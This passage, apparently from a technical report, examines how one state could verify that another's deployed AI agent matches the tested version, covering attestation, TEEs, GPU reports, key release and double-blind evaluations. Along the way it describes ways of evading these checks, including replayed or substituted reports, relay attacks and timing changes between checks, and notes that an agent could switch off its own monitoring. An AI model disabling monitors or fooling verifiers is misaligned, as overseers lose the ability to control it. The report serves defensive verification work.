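4. The verifier follows the certificates in a chain. The chip maker's main key vouches for the chip's identity, often through one or more keys in between, and the chip's identity vouches for the attestation key. Without this chain, as Gloria Z notes, the verifier would know only that some key had signed the report.
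5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recalculates the registers from the log and compares the entries with the reference values.
6. The verifier issues its verdict, and B's government decides what to do about it.

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes this kind of workflow for checking the firmware and software on network equipment.

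Birkholz and colleagues allow the comparison in step 5 to use an exact value, a range or a set of acceptable values. For example, B could require a minimum firmware version or accept any configuration on the agreed list of approved variants.

A would care who sees the evidence, because the log reveals a lot about a classified server, and B's intelligence services could use it to find software with known weaknesses. RFC 9334 describes two ways to pass the evidence along. In the "background-check model", the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. In the "passport model", the server sends its evidence directly to the verifier and gets back a signed result that it can show to others. If a joint body were the verifier, the passport model would let A show B a signed passing result without showing B the log.

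Spina and colleagues go further and put the program that checks the evidence inside the server's TEE or right beside it, so that only the signed result leaves. This would suit A, but B would then depend on a program running on A's hardware. Someone could make the program sign false passes by changing its settings, so Spina and colleagues advise including a hash of the settings in the evidence. B would also need to have examined the program at the test site.

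### Old reports

The nonce stops A from replaying an old report, because the chip's signature has to cover a number that had not been generated when A saved that report. With a 32-byte nonce, A has no realistic chance of guessing the number and preparing a report in advance.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives. The chip could sign the time, but many TEEs have no clock, and A controls the clock outside them. Or a distributor could regularly send a new identifier, the same for all the servers and the verifier. If it did this every hour, a report could be up to about an hour old when B received it, but B would not have to track 64 separate nonces. Each method needs either a fresh value sent to the servers or a clock that B trusts, and both are harder to provide on a network with no outside connection.

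### Reports from a different machine

A could run the tested agent on one server and something else on the other 63. If B accepted a report from any genuine chip with the right measurements, the server running the tested agent could answer all 64 challenges with valid signatures over fresh nonces.

A verifier can avoid this by keeping the public keys of particular devices, instead of accepting every device that the manufacturer vouches for. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that lets only its own laptops onto its network. B could record the attestation keys of the 64 servers before A installs them, and then demand a report signed with each key.

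Research published in 2026 found a similar weakness in the connections that carry attestation reports. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic, begins with a handshake, a few messages in which two computers agree on encryption keys. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the user's computer can check the software at the other end before sending anything confidential.

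*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that the attested TLS protocols it analysed check what software a server runs but not which server it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any other server that runs the same software in a TEE. A single compromised TEE anywhere could undermine all such connections.

Identifying the server would still allow a relay attack, in which an attacker's machine sits between the user and the genuine server. The user receives a valid report from the genuine server but sends data to the attacker. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying the report to the connection during the handshake, including one that puts the server's public key into the report. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model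 of a protocol for attacks, and found all seven insecure. Their model includes attackers who obtain the server's temporary key for the connection, which ordinary software inside the TEE generates.

The findings affect products in use. The researchers informed one vendor in October 2025, and the flaw received a public severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in March 2026. Several vendors have since published security advisories, and in September one of them, Privasys, stopped using attestation that takes place during the handshake. In a talk abstract in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar includes Meta's AI among the affected systems and writes that the Trail of Bits audit had not found the problem there. The September paper, an IETF working draft, still lists Meta's system as vulnerable.

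Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake, when the two computers already share a secret that the report can refer to. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to do this. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses attestation to prove that the server's temporary key came from inside the protected environment. The system holds back all outgoing data until the check succeeds.

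*TEE Anchor* (2026) instead has the server prove which organisation it belongs to. A cloud customer can then refuse any machine that doesn't belong to a company it trusts to prevent physical tampering. This would not reassure B, because A owns the servers.

Equipment between the user and the server can cause the same problem without an attacker. A data centre with 64 servers would probably have a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming requests among them. Spina and colleagues warn that some load balancers decrypt each request and open a new connection to a server. The attestation report then describes the server, but the user is connected to the load balancer, which could send the request anywhere. They recommend load balancers that pass the encrypted data through without decrypting it.

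All of these connection checks protect the person who sends the work. In A's data centre, the sender is one of A's officers, who may not object to an undeclared server. B could ask for terminals that send a task only after the server passes the check, but A owns the terminals too, so B would also need evidence about their software.

### Changes after start-up

A nonce shows when the chip signed the report, but the measurements inside it can be much older. A server that started in January can sign its January measurements in June, and the report will be fresh and genuine even if someone altered the software in March. Someone can also alter the software seconds after the chip signs the report. Birkholz and colleagues accept that no method removes this gap completely, and that the verifier has to decide how old a report may be.

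Restarting the server with different software is the easiest change to catch. A TPM report includes a count of restarts, so B can see whether the server restarted between two reports. Spina and colleagues would discard all trust in a server after a restart and check it again from the beginning.

A can lock the files on disk with dm-verity, a Linux feature that keeps a hash tree of the whole disk, much like the tree for A's weights. Each time the server reads a block, the kernel hashes it and checks it against the root of the tree. If the root is among the kernel's start-up options, the bootloader records it in a register. If anyone edits a file afterwards, reading it will fail, and changing the root requires a restart that B can see.

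A locked disk doesn't protect what the server has already copied into memory or stop an intruder from bringing in a new program by another route. Run-time measurement covers part of this gap. IMA can continue to hash programs after start-up, adding each hash to a register before the program runs. Malicious software that then takes over the machine cannot remove its own entry, because the register has no operation that restores an earlier value.

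The final register value is then hard to predict because programs may start in a different order each day, so B has to check the log entry by entry against a list of permitted programs. Spina and colleagues also warn that IMA works best for compiled programs and may miss scripts that the server loads or generates while running. AI software often relies on such scripts.

One framework for continuous attestation combines three layers of evidence. The platform layer covers the hardware and firmware, and the image layer covers the software that the server loaded. The run-time layer is new. In this layer, monitoring software checks every 60 seconds by default whether anyone has altered important tables inside the kernel or added a module to it. The software also compares new programs and outgoing network connections with lists of permitted ones.

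If a server sends no evidence for twice the normal interval, which is two minutes by default, the system marks it as failed. Otherwise, A could disconnect a server, use it for something else and reconnect it later.

With a fixed timetable, an operator could still make a change just after one check and undo it before the next. Spina and colleagues also want verifiers to be able to demand a check at any moment, which makes such a change much riskier for the operator. If A used an altered setting for six seconds in every minute, a check at a random moment would have a 10% chance of catching it, and thirty such checks would have about a 96% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.9³⁰). This assumes that the checks cover that setting and that A can't restore it between receiving a request and taking the measurement.

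The framework checks the weights when the server decrypts them, but its list of AI controls includes no later check of the copy in memory. Software with enough access could change that copy without starting a new program or opening a new connection. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring can also miss an attacker who changes only data or stays within the program's normal pattern of behaviour. They treat malicious instructions hidden in an agent's inputs as outside the scope of attestation. A new instruction from an officer could likewise change the decisions of A's agent without altering any file that the server measures.

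The agent itself may also make the change, since an agent with access to the server's settings could switch off the monitoring during a task. A's agent should therefore have no permission to alter the monitoring software, which should run in a more privileged part of the machine that the agent's operating system can't modify.

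## Trusted execution environments for large models

Measured boot gives B a record of every program that started on a server, and B has to examine or trust each one. On A's servers, these include the hypervisor, the main operating system and the programs A's staff use to manage the machine. Any of these with enough privilege could rewrite the agent's memory after start-up. A would rather not show B this software, and A's staff update it often.

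With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the verifier needs reference values only for a protected part of the machine, rather than for all its software. The processor sets this part aside, encrypts its memory with a key that other software cannot read, and signs a report that covers only what it loaded there.

Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from replacing a page of a virtual machine's memory with an older encrypted copy. The hypervisor controls which physical memory each of the virtual machine's addresses maps to, so it could do this without being able to read the page. If the page held a safety-filter threshold, the old threshold would return. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that AMD's processors keep a table of which virtual machine owns each page, and at which address. If the hypervisor swaps, moves or replays a page, the hardware raises an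 error that the virtual machine can detect. The hypervisor can still refuse to run the virtual machine.

### Protected virtual machines and their reports

Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single program, which would have left B little code to inspect. But a large model needs drivers, libraries and an operating system, which are hard to fit into one protected program. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX instead protect a whole virtual machine, so existing software can run largely unchanged. B then has to trust an operating system, though only the one inside the virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper on running models in TEEs, notes that this operating system and its services give an attacker more to exploit than a leaner environment would.

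SEV-SNP also divides the virtual machine into four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3. A small monitoring program can run at level 0 while the agent's operating system runs at level 2, where it cannot read or change the monitor. Even an agent that took over its operating system could not tamper with the monitor's code.

When a protected machine starts, a separate security processor on the AMD chip measures its initial memory one page at a time:

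new digest = SHA-384(old digest ‖ hash of the page ‖ its address, type and permissions)

Changing any page changes the final digest, as with the register update in measured boot. The digest covers the firmware, the kernel, its start-up options, a small initial set of files and the processor's starting state. It does not cover anything the machine loads later from disk, including A's terabyte of weights.

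The signed report is about a kilobyte long. These are the fields B would care about most:

| Field | Contents | What B would check |
|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | The final digest of the initial memory | It equals the reference value from the test site |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes chosen by software in the virtual machine | It contains B's nonce and the hash of the manifest |
| POLICY | The rules under which the machine started | Debugging is off, since a debugger could read or alter memory |
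| PLATFORM_INFO | The state of certain hardware protections | The protections that the agreement requires are active |
| REPORTED_TCB | The firmware versions behind the signing key | They are no older than the agreed minimum |
| CHIP_ID | A number unique to the processor | It belongs to one of the 64 declared servers |
| VMPL | The privilege level that requested the report | It is 0, so the request came from the monitor |
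| SIGNATURE | A signature over the rest of the report | It leads back to AMD's main key |

The REPORT_DATA field can be used to cover the weights. Software in the virtual machine hashes the weights and the rest of the configuration as it loads them, and compares the hashes with the manifest. It then requests a report with B's 32-byte nonce and the manifest's 32-byte hash in REPORT_DATA, which together fill the field. The processor signs these bytes without interpreting them. B can trust them only because MEASUREMENT identifies the software that supplied them and B's experts have read that software's code.

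B needs CHIP_ID to know which servers answered. Some cloud companies do not want customers to identify individual processors, so AMD also offers them a signing key whose certificates omit the chip's number. B should refuse reports signed with that key. According to Asad and colleagues, TDX and similar designs differ from SEV-SNP mostly in their names and firmware details.

### Accelerators

The processor's report says nothing about the graphics processing units (GPUs) or other accelerators that do most of a model's arithmetic. They have their own memory and firmware, and a tampered accelerator could compute with different weights. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how a protected virtual machine brings NVIDIA's GPUs under its protection:

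1. Each GPU starts in a protected mode and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The driver in the virtual machine contacts the GPU's firmware. The two agree on a secret key by exchanging messages from which an eavesdropper cannot work the key out.
3. The GPU returns an attestation report, which a verifier compares with the expected firmware and settings.
4. If the report passes, the virtual machine can start sending programs and data to the GPU.

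From then on, the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt what they send each other. The GPU cannot access the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the virtual machine leaves encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU copies and decrypts it. Each message carries a check value and uses a running counter, so the receiver rejects anything that someone has altered or sent twice. Newer processors and Blackwell GPUs can avoid the bounce buffer by encrypting the connection itself.

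A GPU's attestation report covers the chip, its firmware and its mode, but not the model. The software in the virtual machine therefore has to hash the weights, and it should do so just before sending them to the GPU.

B needs both processor and GPU reports. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that checks the GPU's report and the processor's measurements together. Intel also recommends this combined check because GPU attestation alone is incomplete. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request. A has 64 servers with eight GPUs each, so a full round would involve 64 processor reports and 512 GPU reports. On servers with NVIDIA's older Hopper GPUs, the check also covers the switches that connect the GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* includes a test that the connections match the expected layout.

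Two genuine reports can come from unrelated machines. A could combine a processor report from the server running the tested agent with GPU reports from another room. To prevent this, the software in the virtual machine could collect the GPU reports over its own encrypted connections, list them in a document with the manifest's hash, and put the hash of that document in REPORT_DATA. The processor's signature would then cover the GPU reports as well. The industry has no standard way to do this yet. In a June talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of NVIDIA listed such relay and substitution attacks among the problems they had encountered, along with inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards.

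### Built-in protection and bridged accelerators

Some accelerators have no protected mode, but engineers can attach them to a TEE on the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach bridging and compare it with using accelerators that have built-in protection, such as NVIDIA's H100.

| Arrangement | Who can see the unencrypted weights | Evidence available to B |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in protection, with keys only in the accelerator | The accelerator | The accelerator's own report; the main processor only passes encrypted data along |
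| Built-in protection, with a protected virtual machine | The virtual machine and the accelerator | A report from each |
| Bridged accelerator | The virtual machine, the accelerator and anyone who can tap the link between them | The processor's report only |

Bridging relies on the processor or hypervisor to let only the protected software reach the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" because data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted. They worry mainly about theft, but substitution is the greater danger between A and B. A's engineers could attach a device to the link and use it to replace the weights after the virtual machine had hashed them, and the processor's report would still be correct. A GPU with built-in protection would reject the replacement weights because their check value would be wrong.

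B would therefore have good reason to insist on accelerators with built-in protection, and ideally also on a protected virtual machine to run the scaffold. If only the accelerator had a TEE, the prompts, tools and filters would run on an unprotected processor, where A could change them.

### Servers and racks in 2026

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper leaves out the connections between accelerators, which matter a great deal for A's model because its terabyte of weights doesn't fit on one GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the usable memory of a B200 as 183 gigabytes, so the weights alone need six of them. The weights would fit on one server with eight B200s, but not on one with eight 80-gigabyte H100s.

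| NVIDIA generation | Largest protected group | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Eight GPUs in one virtual machine | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Eight GPUs in one virtual machine | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors, according to NVIDIA | Protected, according to NVIDIA |

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential-container software, which runs packaged applications in protected virtual machines, list the Hopper and Blackwell systems but no NVL72 rack. They also require staff to put all of a server's GPUs into protected mode and, in a multi-GPU set-up, to assign them all to one virtual machine. This would suit B, because a second virtual machine on the same server would have no GPU for an undeclared agent. But these are conditions for NVIDIA's support, so B would still have to confirm from the reports that all eight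 GPUs belong to the tested system.

NVIDIA announced protection for the whole Vera Rubin rack in January, with systems due from its partners in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). NVIDIA now describes the rack as in full production. In June, Nertney and Gilson still called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. A would do best to keep each copy of its model within a single Blackwell server, where the protection is already in use. A model that spans several servers also has to send data over the network between them, which Asad and Grunseid consider structurally harder to protect.

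### Releasing the key to the weights

Attestation can tell B that a server is running an altered agent, but the agent keeps working. A system of key release can stop it from starting. The version in *Confidential Inference Systems* works as follows:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key server.
2. A protected machine copies the encrypted weights and generates a temporary pair of keys, one private and one public.
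3. It sends the key server an attestation report that includes the temporary public key.
4. The key server checks the report. If the measurements match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The machine decrypts first the key and then the weights.

A server running the wrong software never receives the key, so it can't decrypt the weights. A could use this internally to stop a careless technician or an intruder from starting an altered agent. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs the weights.

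If A runs the key server, however, A can change the rules whenever it likes. It could also run an unencrypted copy of the weights on other machines. The paper describes two ways to make sure no such copy exists. The owner can destroy the originals after encrypting them, or train the model inside a TEE from the beginning so that nobody ever has the unencrypted weights. B could not verify that A had destroyed every copy. Training in a TEE might produce better evidence, but it would be too late for an agent A has already built.

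Even then, B would need a say over the key. Suppose A and B each choose a random 256-bit number, K_A and K_B, and a protected machine at the test site encrypts the weights with

K = K_A ⊕ K_B

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the two numbers bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ. Someone who has only one of the numbers learns nothing about K. B would keep K_B on its own key server and send it only to machines whose reports pass.

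B could then also withhold K_B from a machine whose report passes. A server that was already running would keep running, because the key would be in its protected memory, but it would need K_B again after every restart. If each of the 64 servers restarts once a month for patches, A would lose about two servers a day and have none left after a month. In a war, B could disable a military system this way. A broken cable or a fault in B's key server would have the same effect. B would also learn from the requests for K_B when each of A's servers restarted, which A might well consider a military secret.

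A would probably want a sealed copy of K_B for emergencies, with B's inspectors checking the seal on their visits. This would remove B's veto, but A could also break the seal to start an altered agent, and B would find out only at the next visit. A neutral third party could hold K_B instead, but it would then have the same veto. Sharing the key seems more realistic for a civilian system whose owner can tolerate an interruption.

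AMD's processors can enforce a measurement at start-up without outside approval. The owner signs a statement of the expected measurement, called an Identity Block, and the security processor will not run the virtual machine if its actual measurement differs. Later reports include a hash of the signing key. A and B could sign the block with a joint key at the test site. Because the block is optional, A could still start an altered machine without one, but that machine's reports would lack the joint key's hash. This would give B evidence of the change, but no way to shut down the system.

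### What protection costs in speed

In published tests, encryption reduces a model's output by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. Each test in the table ran the same model with protection on and off, on servers with Intel TDX. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used a rented server with a single H100. The B200 results come from Asad and Grunseid of the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, and the B300 results come from NVIDIA.

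| Hardware | Model and workload | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), 32 requests at once, long answers | About 1.5% |
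| Eight B200s | The same model and workload | About 3% |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |

Wang and colleagues report larger losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for the H100 because they divide the difference in speed by the slower, protected speed, while the table and the other two sources divide it by the normal speed. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer. NVIDIA's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 workloads in its own table reach that level.

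Most of the variation comes from how often the main processor instructs the GPU to start a new piece of work. On a B200, each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. Asad and Grunseid measured a small model that needed about 185 instructions for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of this delay. When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them also slows generation. In one series of tests on eight B200s, the loss of speed was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens.

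To match the output of its original 64 servers, A would need two more at a 3% loss and 14 more at 17.5%. Loading also slows down. In one comparison, Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from the main processor's memory to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second with protection on and 51.6 with it off. If the eight GPUs in a server loaded their shares of the terabyte at the same time, loading would take about 36 seconds with protection instead of two or three. They did not measure how long attestation or the start-up of a protected machine takes, or how much protection slows a model that runs across several servers. For a model that fits on one server, speed is unlikely to be the reason A refuses.

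### Attested services for the public

Apple, Google and Meta already offer AI services that depend on this technology. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone, and at first ran it only on its own chips in its own data centres. In June it extended the service to Google Cloud. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of hardware trust in the new version: NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Intel's TDX and Google's Titan security chip.

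Apple now has to judge servers in a building that another company controls, so its position is a little like B's. But Google helped design the system and wants it to succeed, and Apple chose its suppliers freely.

The services differ in what outsiders can check:

- **Apple** lets outside security researchers examine the system to verify its privacy promises, according to its announcement, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. One promise is that the servers keep nothing from a request after answering it. Ordinary users rely on those researchers and on the software in their phones.
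- **Google** offers its cloud customers the parts to build a similar service. Google Cloud describes an app that encrypts each prompt so that only the protected server can read it.
- **WhatsApp** lets outsiders see in Cloudflare's log when Meta approves a new version of a component, but not read the models or prompts.

These services show that protected machines can run large models for the public every day. Their users mainly want to know that nobody can read their messages, and a service could keep messages private even if its operator replaced the model every week. B wants to know that the model has not changed. The same attestation reports can be used to check both if the measurements include the weights, but the companies had no reason to design their systems to resist an operator with a state's resources.

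Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use. Fifteen rely on commercial technology already in production, but Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

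## Linking the test result to the deployed system

Attestation can show B which configuration a server loaded, but B also needs evidence that the same configuration passed its test. A can train the next version of the agent to answer B's test questions if it sees them, and B learns military secrets if it sees the agent's weights and prompts. A TEE at the test site could keep both the test and the agent secret. It would run B's test on A's agent, release only a result in a form both states had agreed on, and sign that result together with the manifest's hash. The deployed servers would then have to report the same hash.

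### A double-blind test, step by step

Testers call an evaluation double-blind when neither side sees the other's material. For A and B it could run like this:

| Step | What A learns | What B learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A and B write and compile a test program together | All of the program's code | All of the program's code |
| 2. The test machine starts, creates a fresh pair of keys and sends both states an attestation report with the public key | The agreed program is running, and only this machine can decrypt what A sends | The same about what B sends |
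| 3. Each state encrypts its material and sends it to the machine | The size of B's test | The size of A's configuration |
| 4. The machine publishes the manifest's hash and a salted commitment to the test | The commitment | The manifest's hash |
| 5. The machine runs the test and scores the answers | How long it took | How long it took |
| 6. The processor signs the result together with both values from step 4 | The result | The result |
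| 7. The machine erases its memory and shuts down | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| 8. Each deployed server answers B's challenge with a report that contains the manifest's hash | When B chose to check | Whether that server loaded the tested configuration |

On an AMD processor, the 64 bytes that software can add to a report are enough for step 6:

M ‖ H(T ‖ R ‖ n_A ‖ n_B)

M is the hash of the manifest, T is the commitment to the test, R is the result, and n_A and n_B are nonces from the two states. In step 8, the server's report contains M again and a new nonce from B. B accepts the server if M is the same in both reports. T prevents B from claiming later that it had set a different test.

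A cannot read B's questions, so it has to make sure that B can't use the test to steal the agent. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreed program could let a test run the model without reading individual weights, and limit the output to as little as "pass" or "fail". Such a limit easily protects a terabyte of weights, since even a megabyte of output would reveal at most a millionth of them. It protects the system prompt less well, because a prompt of 2,000 characters takes up only about 16,000 bits. B could write a test that asks the agent to repeat its instructions and then encodes the reply in the scores. With 40 pass-or-fail scores per run, B could copy the whole prompt in 400 runs or fewer. A would therefore also want to limit the number of runs.

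However, a short result doesn't suit the way B's specialists work. They follow up odd answers over several weeks, so they have to read what the agent writes. They could read it at terminals inside the test site and leave their notes there, but A would have to accept that they will remember some of it.

### Attestable Audits and Laminator

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that comes close to this protocol. An auditor and a model developer send encrypted material to a TEE, which runs the audit and publishes a signed record in a public log. When the model is deployed, another TEE fetches the record, hashes the model and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in the record. Each answer to a user comes with an attestation that links the model, its audit result, the prompt and the answer.

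The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE that could use only ordinary processor cores. To save memory, Schnabl and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies).

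| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit model, four cores, in the enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| 4-bit model, four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| 4-bit model, eight cores, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| 16-bit model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much per token as the same number of cores without one, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is the cost of ordinary cores outside the enclave relative to the GPU, so most of the extra cost comes from using CPU cores instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of about five times on GPUs with built-in protection, but the overhead in the later tests on NVIDIA's B200 was much lower.

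The protocol would need two changes for A and B. It lets a developer audit a rounded model and deploy the full one, with a signed record that one came from the other. The two versions in the prototype gave toxic replies at similar rates (2.4% and 2.6%), but their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 points, partly because of other differences in the set-up. B should therefore insist on testing the version that A will deploy. The signature also has to cover the score. The paper describes the audit's attestation as binding the model and the test to the result, but the signing step in the published pseudocode covers only the hashes of the model and the test, so A could publish a better score than the test produced beside a genuine signature.

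Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the audit on TEEs from several makers. B could then rely on whichever maker it trusted, but a flaw in any one of the TEEs could leak A's weights or B's questions.

*Laminator* (2024), by Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, replaces the claims in model cards with signed statements from a TEE. Model cards are fact sheets in which developers describe a model's training and test scores, and readers normally have to trust the developer that they are accurate. Laminator's "proof of evaluation" contains the hashes of the model, the test data and the score. Other proofs cover training, the make-up of the training data, and individual answers. The prototype used Intel's SGX, which limited it to small models that classify data. Asokan reports in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* that a proof of evaluation adds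 at most 0.35% to the running time.

Its successor, *PAL\*M* (2026), by Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, runs language models such as Llama-3.1-8B on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, and includes the GPU's attestation in the evidence. Proof of evaluation added 0.12% to 10.11% to the running time. The overhead was highest when the test data stayed on an outside disk and the software had to hash each record as it read it.

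Asokan also describes how genuine attestations can fail to form a chain. Developers usually process training data before using it, so one attestation may cover the original files and another the processed files, with nothing to show that the second set came from the first. PAL\*M adds attestations for the steps in between. A and B would have the same problem if the test machine hashed 16-bit weights and the deployed servers hashed 8-bit ones. PAL\*M can attest the conversion, which adds 4.7% to the running time, but B's test result would still apply only to the 16-bit agent.

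### Trials between organisations

In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tried out a double-blind test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the institute and Anthropic each kept their material on their own server, next to a made-up stand-in in the same format. A researcher could use the stand-ins to write the test code without seeing the real material. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, and the servers sent their encrypted material to a TEE that combined an AMD processor with an H100 on Microsoft's cloud.

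Neither side risked any secrets, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's tests. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The rest was spent writing and approving the test, which would take far longer between rival governments.

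The first such test with real secrets followed in August 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) announced it as a way to keep test questions away from future models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), says that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute used private prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons, and that Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The H100 ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators trusted their questions to a machine in the model owner's possession, as B would if the test took place in A's building.

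NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research between OpenMined and the US government's AI testing centre, and lists national security among the reasons for keeping models or tests confidential.

Few commercial services let a customer compare the deployed model with the tested one. Ansari notes that neither Google's Vertex AI, which serves Gemini, nor Amazon's Bedrock offers attested answers through its API. Customers have to rely on the model's name and whatever identifiers the provider returns. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found that some model names shared one such identifier, the "system fingerprint". It proposes tying test results to an attested configuration instead, but finds that the key-management system this requires does not yet exist for AI.

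A hash would also show that a new version had not been tested. In September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. If A upgraded its agent without having the new version tested, the new hash would match no signed result, even if the two version numbers looked similar.

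### Receipts for single outputs

A server's report describes what the server loaded, but B may also want to know which system produced a particular decision, for example after an incident. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard receipt that a TEE would sign for every output. The receipt contains hashes of the model, the request, the response and the platform's attestation report, along with the time, the software measurements and a serial number. A could show B the receipt for a disputed decision without revealing the decision.

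The format would need some additions for A's agent:

- The model hash covers the weights, and the system prompt has no field of its own. The receipt does name a "policy version", but that is only a label chosen by the operator.
- The hashes of requests and responses have no salt, so B could guess a short order and confirm the guess.
- A gap in the serial numbers reveals a missing receipt, but the numbering starts again whenever the software restarts.
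- One receipt covers one call to one model, while an agent may make dozens of calls for a single task.

The proposal is an individual's draft that expires on 2 September 2026 and has no standing as an internet standard. Research prototypes fill some of the gaps. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) includes the system prompt in its proof for each output. *KNOX* (2026) covers agents made of several models, such as one that plans, one that acts and one that judges the result. It ties each call to the weights used for it, so the operator cannot quietly replace one of the models. Both hash the weights once and reuse the hash, so a later change to the copy in memory would not appear in the receipts.

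### Proof that a filter ran

An operator could also attest only the part of the system meant to keep it safe. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues put a public safety filter in a TEE and measure it, then load a developer's private agent behind it. For each response, the TEE signs the filter's measurement and a hash of the input and the response. The developer can change the agent without a new audit, and users can still check that the filter ran.

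The researchers tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The check detected the alteration in all 10 trials with altered filter code and all 200 with an altered attestation or response. Running the filters and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. The paper gives the average as 34%, although the four figures in its table average 30%. Each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the smallest ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because the enclave needs much more memory.

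The paper stresses that proof that the filter ran is not proof of safety. One of its filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in the test, and a malicious developer can study a public filter to find ways past it. The TEE also doesn't measure the agent, so an agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the filter. For B, proof that the filter ran could be a useful addition when A changes other parts often, but it cannot replace a hash of the whole configuration.

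### A second system beside the tested one

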